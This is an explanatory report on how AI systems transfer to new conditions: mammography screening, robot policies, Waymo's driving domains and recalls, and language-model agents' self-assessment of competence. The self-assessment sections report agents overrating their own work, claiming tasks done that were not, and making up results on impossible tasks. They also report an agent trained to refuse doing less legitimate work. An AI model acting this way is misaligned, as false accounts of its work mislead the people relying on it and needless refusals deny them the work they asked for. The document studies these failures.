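In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. Researchers there tested a system in which AI scored each mammogram for risk, sent it to one or two radiologists, and marked suspicious areas for them. Earlier evidence had indicated that AI could help find more cancers and reduce reading time. Nobody knew how it would affect interval cancers, which screening misses and which are found before the next round or within two years of a woman's last screening.

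*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the full results for about 106,000 women randomly assigned to one of two screening arrangements.

| | With AI | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers detected at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
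| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

The trial's main aim was to show that AI would not increase interval cancers by more than 20%. The observed rate was 12% lower with AI, with a 95% interval from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the trial met its aim without proving a reduction.

Together with the interval cancers, the detection rates imply that screening found about 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it. Screening therefore found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women with AI, but interval cancers fell by only 0.2. Some of the extra cancers might have grown too slowly to cause symptoms before the next screening, or ever. But detection improved for invasive cancers and not for those still confined to where they began, which makes it less likely that the extra cases were mostly harmless.

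The trial avoided the earlier failures largely because it tested the whole arrangement where it would be used, with real mammograms and the radiologists who would work with the software. Giving experts a good model is not enough. Bean and colleagues cite a study in which radiologists read chest X-rays no better with AI than without it, even though the AI alone outperformed them in both cases. Such thorough testing is rare. A study reported in HealthDay's *Huge gap exists between regulatory authorization, clinical validation of AI medical devices* (2026) found that researchers had evaluated the clinical effectiveness of only three of 1,357 AI devices authorised in the US.

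The result is most likely to extend to other screening programmes that use two readers, similar equipment and the same software. The benefit was consistent across age and breast density, so a programme with older women could adjust the Swedish figures with the transport formula. That adjustment would not account for a different scanner, but the programme could first test the software on it in a silent trial. In the US, one radiologist usually reads each mammogram, so sending low-risk images to a single reader would save nothing. The Swedish trial also doesn't show whether AI would help a radiologist who already works alone.

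## Robots and driverless cars outside the conditions they were tested in

A robot that reaches for a cup in the wrong place misses it at once, whereas a hospital can use a poor sepsis alarm for years before anyone measures how well it works. Failed transfer shows up quickly in physical work because so much varies from one room to the next. The light may be dimmer, the table more slippery, the camera a little higher, or the cup's handle different, and any of these can change what the robot's cameras record or what its movements do.

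Small errors also add up over a sequence of actions. Suppose a chore takes 20 steps, a robot gets each step right 99% of the time, and one failed step ruins the chore. If the failures are independent, the robot finishes the chore 0.99²⁰ ≈ 82% of the time. If its success rate at each step falls to 95% in a new kitchen, the robot finishes only 36% of the time. In practice the drop can be larger, because a slightly wrong movement leaves the arm in a position that its training rarely covered, which makes the next movement more likely to be wrong too. The drop is smaller for a robot that has learned to recover from mistakes.

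### From simulation to the real world

Roboticists call a robot's strategy its policy. They often train policies in simulation, where a robot can practise millions of times without breaking anything. The simulation is the home domain and the real world is the new one. A simulator only approximates friction, weight and how cameras and motors behave, so a policy can work perfectly in simulation and fail on a real robot. Roboticists call this the gap between simulation and reality.

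Suppose a gripper with two fingers has to lift a half-kilogram mug, which weighs about 4.9 newtons. Each finger must press with a force of at least

$$N = \frac{W}{2\mu},$$

where $W$ is the mug's weight and $\mu$ is the coefficient of friction, a measure of how well the fingers grip the surface. If friction in the simulator is always 0.5, the policy needs 4.9 newtons per finger and may learn to press with 5.5. If the real mug is wet and its friction is 0.3, the gripper needs 8.2 newtons and drops it.

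One remedy is domain randomisation, in which engineers change the simulator's settings between practice runs. If friction varies between 0.3 and 0.7, a policy that always presses with 5.5 newtons will often drop the mug in training, so it learns to press harder or to tighten its grip when the mug slips. Engineers can also vary lighting, camera position and weight, hoping that real conditions will fall within the range the policy was trained on. Randomisation adds the kind of variety missing from the textbook agent's records, in which every book had a product code.

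One drawback of the method is that a grip firm enough for a wet mug may crush a paper cup. The method also prepares the robot only for conditions that the engineers thought to vary. If they never simulated a cable dragging on the arm, the policy has not been trained to handle one.

### General robot policies under changed conditions

Many recent policies are vision-language-action models, neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into a robot's movements. Developers often test them on LIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks for a robot arm, and several succeed more than 95% of the time. But Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *LIBERO-PRO* that the test tasks are the same as the training tasks, with the objects moved too little for a person to notice. A high score therefore shows only that a policy works in the domain it was trained in.

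When Zhou and colleagues moved the objects further, the success rates of two well-known policies, OpenVLA and π0, fell from over 90% to zero on some groups of tasks. The arm kept reaching for where the object had been during training. It did the same when the researchers removed the object, and it made nearly the same movements when they replaced the instruction with random letters.

*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten policies on seven kinds of change, one at a time. The table gives the success rates of four of the policies.

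| Policy | Nothing changed | Camera moved | Arm starts in a new position | New lighting | New background |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 59.7% | 37.2% | 85.8% | 92.4% |
| OpenVLA-OFT without a wrist camera | 95.3% | 16.8% | 43.7% | 68.2% | 92.5% |
| π0 | 94.2% | 15.8% | 6.6% | 79.6% | 78.5% |
| π0-fast | 85.5% | 66.4% | 24.8% | 73.0% | 67.7% |

The researchers turned the camera by as little as 2 degrees, but they also made large changes, such as moving it to twice its original distance. Even so, the results show that standard test scores were a poor guide to performance under these changes. π0-fast scored lower than π0 on the standard test but four times as high when the camera moved. OpenVLA-OFT's score fell much less with a wrist camera than without one, probably because a wrist camera moves with the hand and keeps nearly the same view of the object.

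Rewording the instructions did less harm than most of the other changes. OpenVLA-OFT coped with new wording largely by ignoring the instructions. It did about as well on one group of tasks when given no instruction at all. When the researchers asked for tomato sauce instead of the alphabet soup it had trained with, its success rate fell almost to zero, and it often went for the soup.

Testing one change at a time also makes transfer look easier than it is. A real kitchen usually differs from a laboratory in several ways at once. If two changes don't interact, and one leaves 80% of a policy's original success rate and the other leaves 70%, together they should leave 56%. Fei and colleagues tested pairs of changes on OpenVLA-OFT, with 2,000 trials per pair, and its success rate was consistently lower than this calculation predicts.

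Policies have improved a lot since then. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports that one policy, ABot-M0, scored 96.75% on the standard tasks and 80.03% on the 10,030 changed versions in LIBERO-Plus, without extra training. *ΔWAM* (2026) reached 87.8% on the changed versions overall and 96.2% when the arm started in a new position, the change π0 had failed on. It scored only 60.9% with a moved camera and 58.4% with a new arrangement of objects.

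Camera position remains a common weakness. In *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), one policy handled blurred and noisy images better than any other tested, but its success rate fell by 78.8 percentage points, to 9.8%, when the camera moved. *LIBERO-MOR* (2026) tested the policy GR00T-N1.7 at three levels of camera shift, and its success rate fell from 63% to 46% to 29%. Adding increasing numbers of irrelevant objects to the scene did not lower its success rate.

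The tests above all took place in simulation. *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and Lee, 2025) compared seven general policies on real robots at seven universities, in more than 600 paired trials. People at each site chose their own tasks and surroundings, and the paper found that this method ranked the policies more accurately than a fixed set of tasks did. A ranking shows which policy works best in unfamiliar places, but not how much each policy's performance dropped outside its own laboratory.

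### What varied training data buys

Fei and colleagues also trained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 simulated runs with varied conditions. Its success rate on the changed tasks rose from 67.9% to 79.5%. With a moved camera it rose from 55.6% to 92.8%, but with a new starting position only from 21.7% to 30.3%. The gains were this uneven even though the same automated process generated both the training runs and the tests, which is close to the best case for randomisation, where the engineers know what will vary.

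Training on varied conditions can also make a policy worse in its original ones. In *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026), a policy trained with a single camera position succeeded 91.1% of the time with the camera in that position and 16.8% with it moved. Training on a mixture of positions raised success with moved cameras to 74.7% but lowered success with the original position to 78.7%. The loss disappeared when the researchers showed the policy the same moment from two positions and trained it to act consistently in both. It then succeeded 94.2% of the time with the original position and 87.2% with moved cameras. The way a designer uses varied data therefore matters, as well as the amount.

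The best evidence that a robot can work in an unfamiliar place comes from *π0.5* (2025), which tested the successor to π0 only in places absent from its training. The paper took most of its measurements in mock homes, where conditions could be repeated, and finished with multi-stage household chores in three real homes. This is a much harder test of transfer than LIBERO's usual one, though three homes can't represent the full range of kitchens and bedrooms.

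π0.5 also did better in the simulated tests. When Zhou and colleagues moved objects in one group of tasks, it succeeded 38% of the time, while π0 and OpenVLA never did. It kept working until an object was about 0.4 of the simulator's units from its usual place, twice as far as the other two. On LIBERO-Plus it scored 84.6%, compared with 53.6% for π0. Zhou and colleagues attribute its advantage to more varied training data and a larger network, and these comparisons can't separate the two. With either explanation, π0.5 still failed when an object was far enough away.

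### A written boundary for driverless cars

A driverless car that misjudges a junction may kill someone, whereas a robot arm can try again after missing a cup. Makers of driverless cars therefore specify where and when the car may drive itself, rather than relying only on a policy that can handle every situation.

The engineering standard SAE J3016 defines a driving system's operational design domain as the operating conditions under which it "is specifically designed to function", as quoted in BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023). These conditions can include places, weather, times of day, and road or traffic features that must be present or absent. Standardland's *ODD* gives the example of a vehicle that may drive only within a set area, in daylight and at up to 25 mph. Another example is a system designed only for freeways, in slow traffic and fair weather, on well-maintained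 roads that are not under construction.

Real domains can be much wider. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, began public driverless rides in 2020 in the suburbs east of Phoenix, Arizona. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) describes that domain as parts of Chandler, Mesa and Tempe, at any hour, on roads with speed limits up to 45 mph.

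An operational design domain is the clearest working example of a declared competence boundary. A competence boundary is the line between the tasks an agent can do to a stated standard and the tasks it can't. Declaring it means saying in advance where you think that line is, and the declaration can be wrong. Under guidance from the University of York, a developer has to show that the car can drive safely while the domain's conditions hold, detect when they no longer hold, and then reach a safe state, for instance by handing control to a human driver. If the developer can't show that the car is safe enough, it may have to narrow the conditions.

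The company that owns the textbook agent could write a similar document. It might allow only textbooks with a product code, priced under $100, on one named website. The agent would also need a way to notice a listing without a code, and an instruction to skip it. This would keep the agent out of phones however confident it was. (Whether AI agents can find their own limits, without anyone writing them down, is the subject of the next section.)

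### How Waymo enters a city

Waymo doesn't assume that a car which drives well in Phoenix will drive well in San Diego. Its process, as described by the company and in Axios' *Waymo debuts in Minneapolis* (2025), has roughly six steps:

1. Human drivers take cars with cameras and other sensors around the city to map it and collect data on local roads.
2. The cars drive themselves with a trained specialist in the driver's seat, in the centre first and then further out.
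3. Waymo compares their driving with a proven baseline, looks for local peculiarities, and adjusts and retests the software where necessary.
4. The cars drive with nobody at the wheel, and only employees ride in them.
5. Waymo gradually admits members of the public.
6. Anyone can hail a ride.

The third step, from Waymo's *Safe, Routine, Ready* (2025), overlaps with the others. Waymo measures transfer by testing whether the car meets the baseline in the new city, and a specialist can take over during testing.

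Waymo's cars in San Diego still needed a human aboard in November 2025. In July 2026, Waymo announced in *From the road* (2026) that they would soon drive without one, with employees as the first passengers. The first public riders followed in September, according to Waymo's *Welcoming our first riders in Denver, San Diego, and Tampa* (2026), and Waymo opened the service to everyone on 14 October. Two weeks later, the company added nearly 250 square miles across five markets, including San Diego (Lambert, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*, 2026).

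Waymo's rollout has tended to go faster in each new city. Its chief product officer, Saswat Panigrahi, told McCracken (2025, *Waymo's robotaxi service goes fully autonomous in 5 more US cities*) that experience of fast roads in Phoenix and narrow streets in San Francisco had sped up the rollout in Los Angeles, and that Austin and Atlanta were faster still. Panigrahi also compared the crowd leaving a basketball game in San Francisco with people crossing from the beach in Miami, two scenes that look very different but pose much the same problem for the car.

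When a company knows that an important condition will be different in a new city, it can first prepare somewhere else that has that condition. Waymo prepared its software for Denver's snowy winters with training runs in the Sierra Nevada, Michigan and New York, according to Quartz (2026).

### Failures inside the boundary

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road. Transport Topics reported that the road was in San Antonio. The car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove on, according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which Waymo filed with NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator. The same day, Waymo restricted the conditions in which its cars could operate, using weather controls and map changes to keep them off faster roads at high risk of flooding. It later recalled 3,791 vehicles.

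The approved conditions had already allowed the car to drive where this could happen. Nobody had excluded roads that were both fast and at high risk of flooding. Conditions defined by place, speed and weather can miss a dangerous combination like this even when each part of it is familiar. The sensors worked, but the car had no adequate response to what they detected, so better detection alone would not have kept it out of the water. The car therefore met only part of the York guidance.

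An agent can also fail under conditions it was tested in because its strategy has changed. In autumn 2025, Waymo cars that had stopped for school buses sometimes drove off while the bus's lights were still flashing. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces this to a software release of 20 August. The cars already had a rule to avoid blocking priority vehicles, including school buses, and it had not caused the problem before. The release changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do, so the software could now treat a waiting car as blocking the bus and move the car to clear the road.

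Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations related to the fault and no collisions, and it recalled 3,067 vehicles. It began installing a fix on 5 November and finished on 17 November. Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* reports that Austin's school district complained of further violations after the company had assured it that updates were in place. The gradual installation may explain some of these violations. The streets and buses had not changed, so checking the operational design domain would not have revealed the problem. A safe driving record depends partly on the software version that produced it, so it is weaker evidence about a different version. The same applies to the textbook agent's record if its developer replaces the underlying model.

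### Freeways in 2026

Waymo began carrying passengers on freeways in Los Angeles, Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area in November 2025, after years of testing. Panigrahi expected the freeway service to spread quickly to other markets because highways "do look much more similar across states" than surface streets do.

Waymo's driverless cars soon had trouble with construction zones. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists six events in Phoenix in April 2026 in which they drove past ramp-closure signs into planned work zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving while it improved the cars' response to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction. They had either failed to recognise the work zone or given too much weight to avoiding other hazards.

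Panigrahi may well have been right about highways. But the cars run much the same software everywhere, so if highways are alike, a fault found on one is likely to appear on others. The fix for closed ramps in Phoenix also didn't prevent a different mistake with cones a month later. Construction is a foreseeable condition, since it is in the textbook example of what a freeway system excludes. But excluding it helps only if the car can recognise a work zone or has a map that shows it.

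The failures continued in the autumn. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eleven closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 9 November, none involving a collision or injury. Another car tried to pass police officers who were slowing traffic on a Bay Area freeway. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways from 11 November until the company shows that it has fixed the problem (KQED, *'Hazard to Public Safety'*). Waymo then stopped freeway rides in all its other markets (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). Later that month it issued two recalls covering all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles, one for closed freeway lanes and one for cars that didn't stay stopped when police signalled them to.

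These failures don't show that Waymo's driving transfers badly in general. The company says its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers, and cars with a low crash rate can still repeat mistakes in situations that make up a small part of all driving. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that Waymo was operating in 15 US cities in mid-November. Because Waymo can set the permitted roads separately from the rest of the domain, it could stop using freeways and keep carrying passengers on ordinary streets.

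## Whether agents know the limits of their own competence

Waymo writes down where its cars may drive, but few other AI agents come with such a document. One alternative is to ask the agent whether it can do a task. When researchers asked many language models this, most predicted success far more often than they achieved it. Their answers still gave some information about which tasks they would fail.

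An agent's competence boundary depends on the standard it has to meet. The textbook agent needs a 70% success rate to break even on phones, so a kind of phone is inside its boundary only if at least 70% of the agent's purchases of that kind would make a profit. In-advance confidence is the probability of success that an agent states before it attempts a task. The agent has to base this estimate on the task alone, because it has no finished work to inspect.

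### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration is how closely an agent's stated probabilities match its actual success rates. A well-calibrated agent completes about 80% of the tasks it gives an 80% chance of success. Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to tasks the agent will complete than to tasks it will fail. An agent can have either one without the other.

Suppose two agents look at the same ten phones, six of which would resell at a profit. As before, a good phone earns $60 and a bad one loses $140, so each agent buys only if it thinks the chance of a profit is above 70%.

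| | Stated chance for the six good phones | Stated chance for the four bad phones | Phones bought | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 60% | 60% | None | $0 |
| Agent B | 95% | 90% | All ten | −$200 |

Agent A is perfectly calibrated but can't tell which phones are more likely to make a profit. Agent B ranks the phones perfectly, but it loses money because it expects 93% of them to make a profit when only 60% will. B is still more useful than A to anyone who has seen its past results. An owner who let B buy only the phones it gave at least a 92% chance of making a profit would earn $360. A cutoff wouldn't help with A, because A gives every phone the same chance.

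Researchers usually measure discrimination with the AUC, which here measures how well an agent's stated probabilities separate the tasks it will complete from those it will fail. Agent A scores 0.5 and agent B scores 1. To measure calibration, researchers group the stated probabilities into bands and average the gap between the stated and actual success rates across the bands.

In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) trained a real model that resembled agent A. For each maths problem, the model first chose whether to solve it or pass it to a stronger system. It chose to solve 82.4% of the problems and could solve 81.8%, but it made the right choice for only 79.0%. Attempting every problem would have been the right choice slightly more often, for 81.8% of them.

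### Why neighbouring tasks are a poor guide

The difficulty of a task doesn't reliably predict whether an agent can do it. *ClawTrack* (2026) gave agents up to three tries at each of 320 everyday tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 completed 71.6% of the tasks that required it to recover from unexpected errors, but only 25.6% of those that required it to understand images or other media. Its successor, Opus 4.8, completed more of the media tasks (46.2%) but fewer of the error-recovery tasks (65.7%). An owner who had mapped the older model's limits would have had to map them again for the new one.

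Most tasks need several abilities, and an agent can fail because it lacks one of them. Buying a textbook and buying a phone both involve reading a listing and deciding whether the price is low. But a phone buyer may also have to judge from a photo whether the screen is cracked. An agent that reads text well but photos badly could buy thousands of textbooks without revealing this weakness, then fail at buying phones even though the job looks the same.

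### A dollar for success, a dollar for failure

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) reports three experiments on Llama, GPT and Claude models. In the first, the researchers showed each model 1,140 Python programming tasks and asked it to estimate its chance of solving each one in a single attempt. The instructions warned that a later failure would be a very costly mistake. Each model then attempted the tasks separately.

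Every model overestimated its success rate. Most still did better than chance at predicting which tasks they would solve, but newer and larger models were not generally better at this. Only the Claude models tended to improve as their general ability increased. The researchers switched off hidden reasoning because a model could otherwise have solved the task before stating its probability of success, so the same models might give different estimates in normal use.

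In the second experiment, the model played a contractor. It received nine offers in a row, each for one programming task, and could accept or decline each one. A correct solution paid $1 and an incorrect one cost $1. The model could see the earlier offers, decisions and results, so it could learn from them.

To build the game, the researchers used 271 tasks that all the models had solved and 193 that all had failed. The other 676 had divided the models, so one model's limits are a poor guide to another's. The researchers made 512 sequences, one for each possible pattern of nine solvable and unsolvable tasks, so half of all offers were solvable. A model that accepted every offer or declined every offer would make nothing on average, while a model with perfect knowledge of its limits would make 50 cents per offer.

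GPT-4.1 hardly changed its estimates after failing and kept earning about nothing. Claude 3.5 Sonnet became more selective, and by the fifth offer it was accepting about half the contracts. Its profits rose, and so did those of the other Sonnet models and GPT-4.5. But all the models expected to succeed more than half the time, even after failing at half of what they had tried. Most also became only slightly better at telling solvable tasks from unsolvable ones, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet didn't improve at all.

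A model can earn more by accepting fewer contracts, even if it gets no better at judging which ones it can solve. Suppose it faces 100 contracts, can solve 50 of them, and gains $1 for each success and loses $1 for each failure. If it accepts them all, it breaks even. If the 50 it rates highest include 32 it can solve, accepting only those 50 earns it 32 − 18 = $14. This works only if its ratings are better than chance. If it ranked the contracts at random, it could solve about 25 of its top 50, and on average it would earn nothing however selective it was.

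The models' main error was that their probability estimates were too high. Given those estimates, their choices were roughly rational. Each model mostly accepted contracts above a certain stated probability and declined those below it, though the cutoff could depend on its winnings so far. The models were also risk-averse. A model that is undecided at a stated probability of 75% is treating the loss of a dollar as three times as bad as the gain of one, because 0.75 / 0.25 = 3. This caution partly offset their optimism, and it explains how a small drop in confidence could produce a large drop in acceptances.

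In the third experiment, ten models worked on 499 software repair tasks from SWE-bench Verified, with up to 70 actions per task. After each action, the model estimated its chance of eventually succeeding. The estimates mostly didn't improve as the models became familiar with each task, contrary to what Barkan and colleagues expected. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became substantially less overconfident. Only four of the ten models were significantly better at distinguishing their successes from their failures after finishing than after their first action. The Sonnet models quickly gained confidence on tasks they would complete, but also gained it, more slowly, on tasks they would fail. Models that reasoned at length before acting did no better than the others.

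People may not be much better than models at knowing the limits of their own competence. Barkan and colleagues cite a comparison by Cash and others in which models could tell which questions they would get right about as well as people could, or better. The comparison used trivia questions and hand-drawn pictures.

### Before, during and after the work

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested whether estimates of success improve once there is a solution to look at. They used three leading models and 100 harder software tasks, which typically required changes to several files. A second copy of each model, which could read the code but not run it, estimated the chance of success before the work, at three points during it, and afterwards.

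| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Average estimate before the work | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| Average estimate after the work | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| AUC before the work | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| AUC after the work | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |

Estimates made before the work distinguished successes from failures slightly better in all three models, although the copy making them had less information. With 100 tasks, none of these differences is statistically significant. For example, GPT-5.2-Codex's AUC before the work could plausibly be from 0.50 to 0.75. The consistent direction hints that the earlier estimates may be better, and the results don't support the idea that a model judges its chances better once it can see the finished solution.

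Kaddour and colleagues suspect that a plausible solution distracts the model from how hard the task was. In one case, a web browser needed a new dark-mode setting. Before the attempt, the model gave a 45% chance of success and correctly named the main risk, that the solver might not know the setting's exact name. After seeing a tidy solution, it raised its estimate to 82%, but the solution failed.

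Doubts that arose during the work were no more useful. Claude's average estimate of its chance of success fell from 58% when it was a quarter of the way through to 17% when it was three quarters through, which was below its actual success rate. Its confidence fell more on the tasks it went on to complete (46 points) than on those it failed (38 points). An owner who stopped the agent whenever it lost confidence would have stopped a slightly larger share of the successful attempts than of the failed ones.

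Telling the second copy to look for bugs lowered the estimates it made after the work to between 47% and 62%. Gemini's and Claude's estimates fell further on failed work than on sound work, which suggests that the search found real problems, but GPT's fell by about the same amount on both. Rescaling GPT's original estimates to fit past results gave an average calibration error of 1 percentage point, compared with 30 for the bug search.

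The best time to ask an agent how confident it is also depends on the task. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) had five open-weight models answer difficult research questions, mostly by searching the web. The models' stated confidence had an average AUC of 0.85 at the end but no more than 0.60 halfway through. The agents often changed their line of search, so their early confidence concerned one they later abandoned. At the end, they could check whether their answer fitted the clues in the question, whereas the reviewers in the software study couldn't run the code. A researcher can discard a doubtful answer and start again, but late estimates are still of limited use to an agent considering phones, because it can't always return one it has already bought.

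### What overconfidence costs

If success gains a dollar and failure loses one, an agent with a probability $p$ of success gains an average of

$$p - (1-p) = 2p - 1$$

dollars per task. An agent that expects to succeed 77% of the time therefore expects to gain $0.54 a task. If it actually succeeds 22% of the time, it loses $0.56. Those are Gemini's figures for finished work. Before the work it expected 99%, which would imply a gain of $0.98.

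Overestimating the success rate is more expensive in the phone trade because a bad phone costs more than a good one earns. An agent that expected to succeed 77% of the time would forecast a profit of $14 a phone, but at a 22% success rate it would lose $96 a phone.

Overconfidence does harm only when it changes a decision. An agent that expects to succeed 95% of the time but succeeds 80% of the time should still accept an even bet on its success. An overconfident agent accepts a task it should decline when its stated probability of success is above the break-even point but its true probability is below it. Requiring a higher stated probability before an overconfident agent accepts a task can prevent some of these mistakes, but it helps the agent choose among tasks only if the agent tends to give higher probabilities to tasks it is more likely to complete.

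### Newer models

Models from the second half of 2026 are far more capable, but they still tend to overestimate themselves. *EmbodiedMonitor* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, on 100 tasks each in simulated homes, ranging from waving a hand to chores with several parts. Before starting each task, the models forecast which parts they would complete and stated their confidence in that forecast. They generally predicted near-complete success. They lowered their forecasts as they worked, but even after finishing they overestimated what they had done.

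The researchers sometimes made an action fail without announcing it, for instance by having the simulated body drop what it was holding. In one case, it dropped a piece of bread that the model was supposed to eat. The model inferred from its empty hand that it had eaten the bread, although the bread was visible on the floor.

The confidence models stated before starting a task predicted whether their forecast would be exactly right with an AUC of 0.72 to 0.87. Most forecasts were of complete success, so this is probably close to how well confidence separated the tasks a model would complete from those it wouldn't. The AUC looks much better than the 0.53 to 0.64 that Kaddour and colleagues found, but the two sets of tasks are hard to compare. The tasks here ranged from waving to multi-part chores, which makes it easy to guess which are risky. A model's general strength was also an unreliable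 guide to its results. GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Haiku 5.5 outperformed Sol and Sonnet, the higher-tier models in their families, both at the tasks and at judging their own progress.

Rescaling the stated confidence to fit past results improved calibration for every model. When asked whether its latest action had made progress, Gemini 3.8 Flash was about as confident when wrong as when right. After the correction, its calibration error was just 0.03%, but all its answers had nearly the same confidence, so that confidence was still little help in telling right answers from wrong ones.

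Whether a model overrates or underrates its own work can also change from one version to the next. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) describes preliminary tests in which models rebuilt computer programs and then scored their own work out of 100. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 overrated themselves by about 20 points on average. GPT-5.6 Sol also overrated itself, sometimes claiming a score in the mid-90s for work that scored below 50. But Claude Opus 5 usually underrated itself, typically by more than 10 points. Subtracting 20 points from each self-assigned score would have roughly corrected Opus 4.8's average but made Opus 5's less accurate.

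### Knowing a limit and acting on it

An agent may recognise a limit and then ignore it. In *From Knowing to Acting*, Li, Yue and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 1,076 tasks. Some tasks needed outside tools, such as a live weather service, and others, such as translation, needed none. The researchers asked each model which tools it would need, then let it work freely and recorded which ones it used. On the tasks that needed no tools, GPT-5 scored 94 out of 100 for its stated choice but only 59 for its behaviour, because it called unnecessary tools. GPT-5.5 scored 68 and 33. GPT-4o scored higher for its behaviour (46) than for its stated choice (24).

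This benchmark measures whether a model knows when it needs help, not whether it can predict success. *Agentic Self-Awareness* (Chen, Hayashi and colleagues, 2026) came closer to the textbook agent's problem by using impossible tasks. One task required eleven lost records when only five had ever existed. GPT-5.5 identified the obstacle in 54 of 64 such tasks, but it also declined for the right reason without making up a result in only 26.

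Chen and colleagues then used an automated search to improve the instructions and control software around the model. On the tasks used for the search, the share of correct refusals rose from 45% to 94%. But when a similar search on customer-service tasks rewarded only correct refusals, the resulting agent did no better on new impossible tasks. It also completed only 9 of 32 new possible tasks, compared with 19 before, so rewarding an agent only for stopping may simply make it do less.

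### A signal that training can improve

Models carry some usable information about their limits even without special training. *Search2Skill* (Ye, Lan and colleagues, 2026) let four Qwen3 models choose between answering science questions directly and searching for outside help. The models sought help 27 to 36 percentage points more often on questions they went on to get wrong. An agent could use this signal to decide when to ask someone, although it would still miss some of its failures.

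Training can improve an agent's judgement of its own limits. In Yang and colleagues' maths study, the most successful method rewarded the model whenever it correctly chose between solving a problem and passing it on. This raised the share of correct choices to 87.8%, and the skill carried over to the other subjects and question sets the researchers tried. A simpler method, which trained the model to output the correct choice directly, left the models with on average only about a third of their original performance in maths and a fifth in science. Because training can change the very abilities a model is learning to judge, anyone who trains an agent this way should measure its abilities again afterwards.

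Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained a small model on text-based household tasks, rewarding it for stating probabilities close to the eventual outcome. Its calibration error fell from 0.42 to below 0.12 without loss of performance. The trained model could tell from its first step which tasks it was likely to fail. It was much less able to tell a good attempt from a bad one at the same task, so it had mainly learned which tasks were hard. That knowledge is useful for deciding what to attempt, but it came from practice in the domain where Hathidara tested it. (Training an agent to go and find out what it doesn't know is a separate matter, which comes later.)

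### Predicting success from the task's demands

An owner can also predict an agent's success without asking it. ADeLe, a method from researchers at Cambridge, Microsoft and other institutions, rates how much a task demands of abilities such as reasoning and specialist knowledge. A model's results on rated tasks show its strengths and weaknesses. A separate predictor then uses the ratings to estimate whether the model will succeed at a task it has never tried. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's collection of rated tasks, *ADeLe v1.0*, has 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, rated on 18 scales.

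This approach deals directly with the uneven boundary, because two tasks that look alike can have different ratings. It works less well on unfamiliar kinds of task. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) tested this by withholding whole tasks or whole benchmarks from the predictor's training. The predictor's calibration error stayed low, meaning it could still predict roughly how often a model would succeed. Its discrimination declined, meaning it was less able to predict which questions the model would get right. The researchers attribute the decline mainly to training data that covered too few combinations of demands, and they expect more varied data to fix it.

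More data wouldn't necessarily help with phones. "Decide from this listing whether the item will resell at a profit" would get similar ratings for a textbook and a phone unless the person or model rating it already knew about hidden faults. If nothing in the listing indicates a worn battery, even a more capable agent can't detect it from the listing.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

A detector of unfamiliar inputs measures how much a new case differs from those an agent has handled and flags the case if the difference is too large. It needs no results from the new domain. In the Toronto kidney trial, such a detector might have flagged the new images' different file format, which the doctors could easily overlook.

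The detector responds to differences in what it measures, whether or not they affect the outcome. If it compares only discounts, photo quality and description length, phones may look like textbooks, and it will fail to flag them. If it also compares titles, it will flag every phone, but also every sealed printer cartridge, even though the textbook rule might work well for cartridges. It may also entirely miss a shift in the rule.

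Some researchers try to detect unfamiliar situations by measuring how uncertain a model is about its next words. Before training, this measure predicted success better than the model's stated confidence did in all three of Hathidara's test environments. After training, its AUC in a simulated online shop was 0.43, worse than chance, because the model had become most certain of its wording on steps that led to failure. Low uncertainty may therefore mean only that the model is repeating a habit.

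### Relying on a track record

A track record avoids the agent's optimism because it counts actual outcomes. *Self-Aware Recursively Self-Improving Agents for Personal Singularity* (2026) proposes a separate record for each family of tasks, which the system updates only from verified outcomes. A success or failure at a related task also counts, weighted by how similar the two tasks are. The design has no test results, but the weight's effect on the estimate is easy to work out.

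Suppose the agent has bought 1,000 textbooks, 780 of them profitably, and then 20 phones, 8 of them profitably. Let $w$ be the weight of one textbook result relative to one phone result. If the record starts with one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, a common way to represent having no evidence, the estimated success rate for phones is

$$\frac{1 + 780w + 8}{2 + 1000w + 20}.$$

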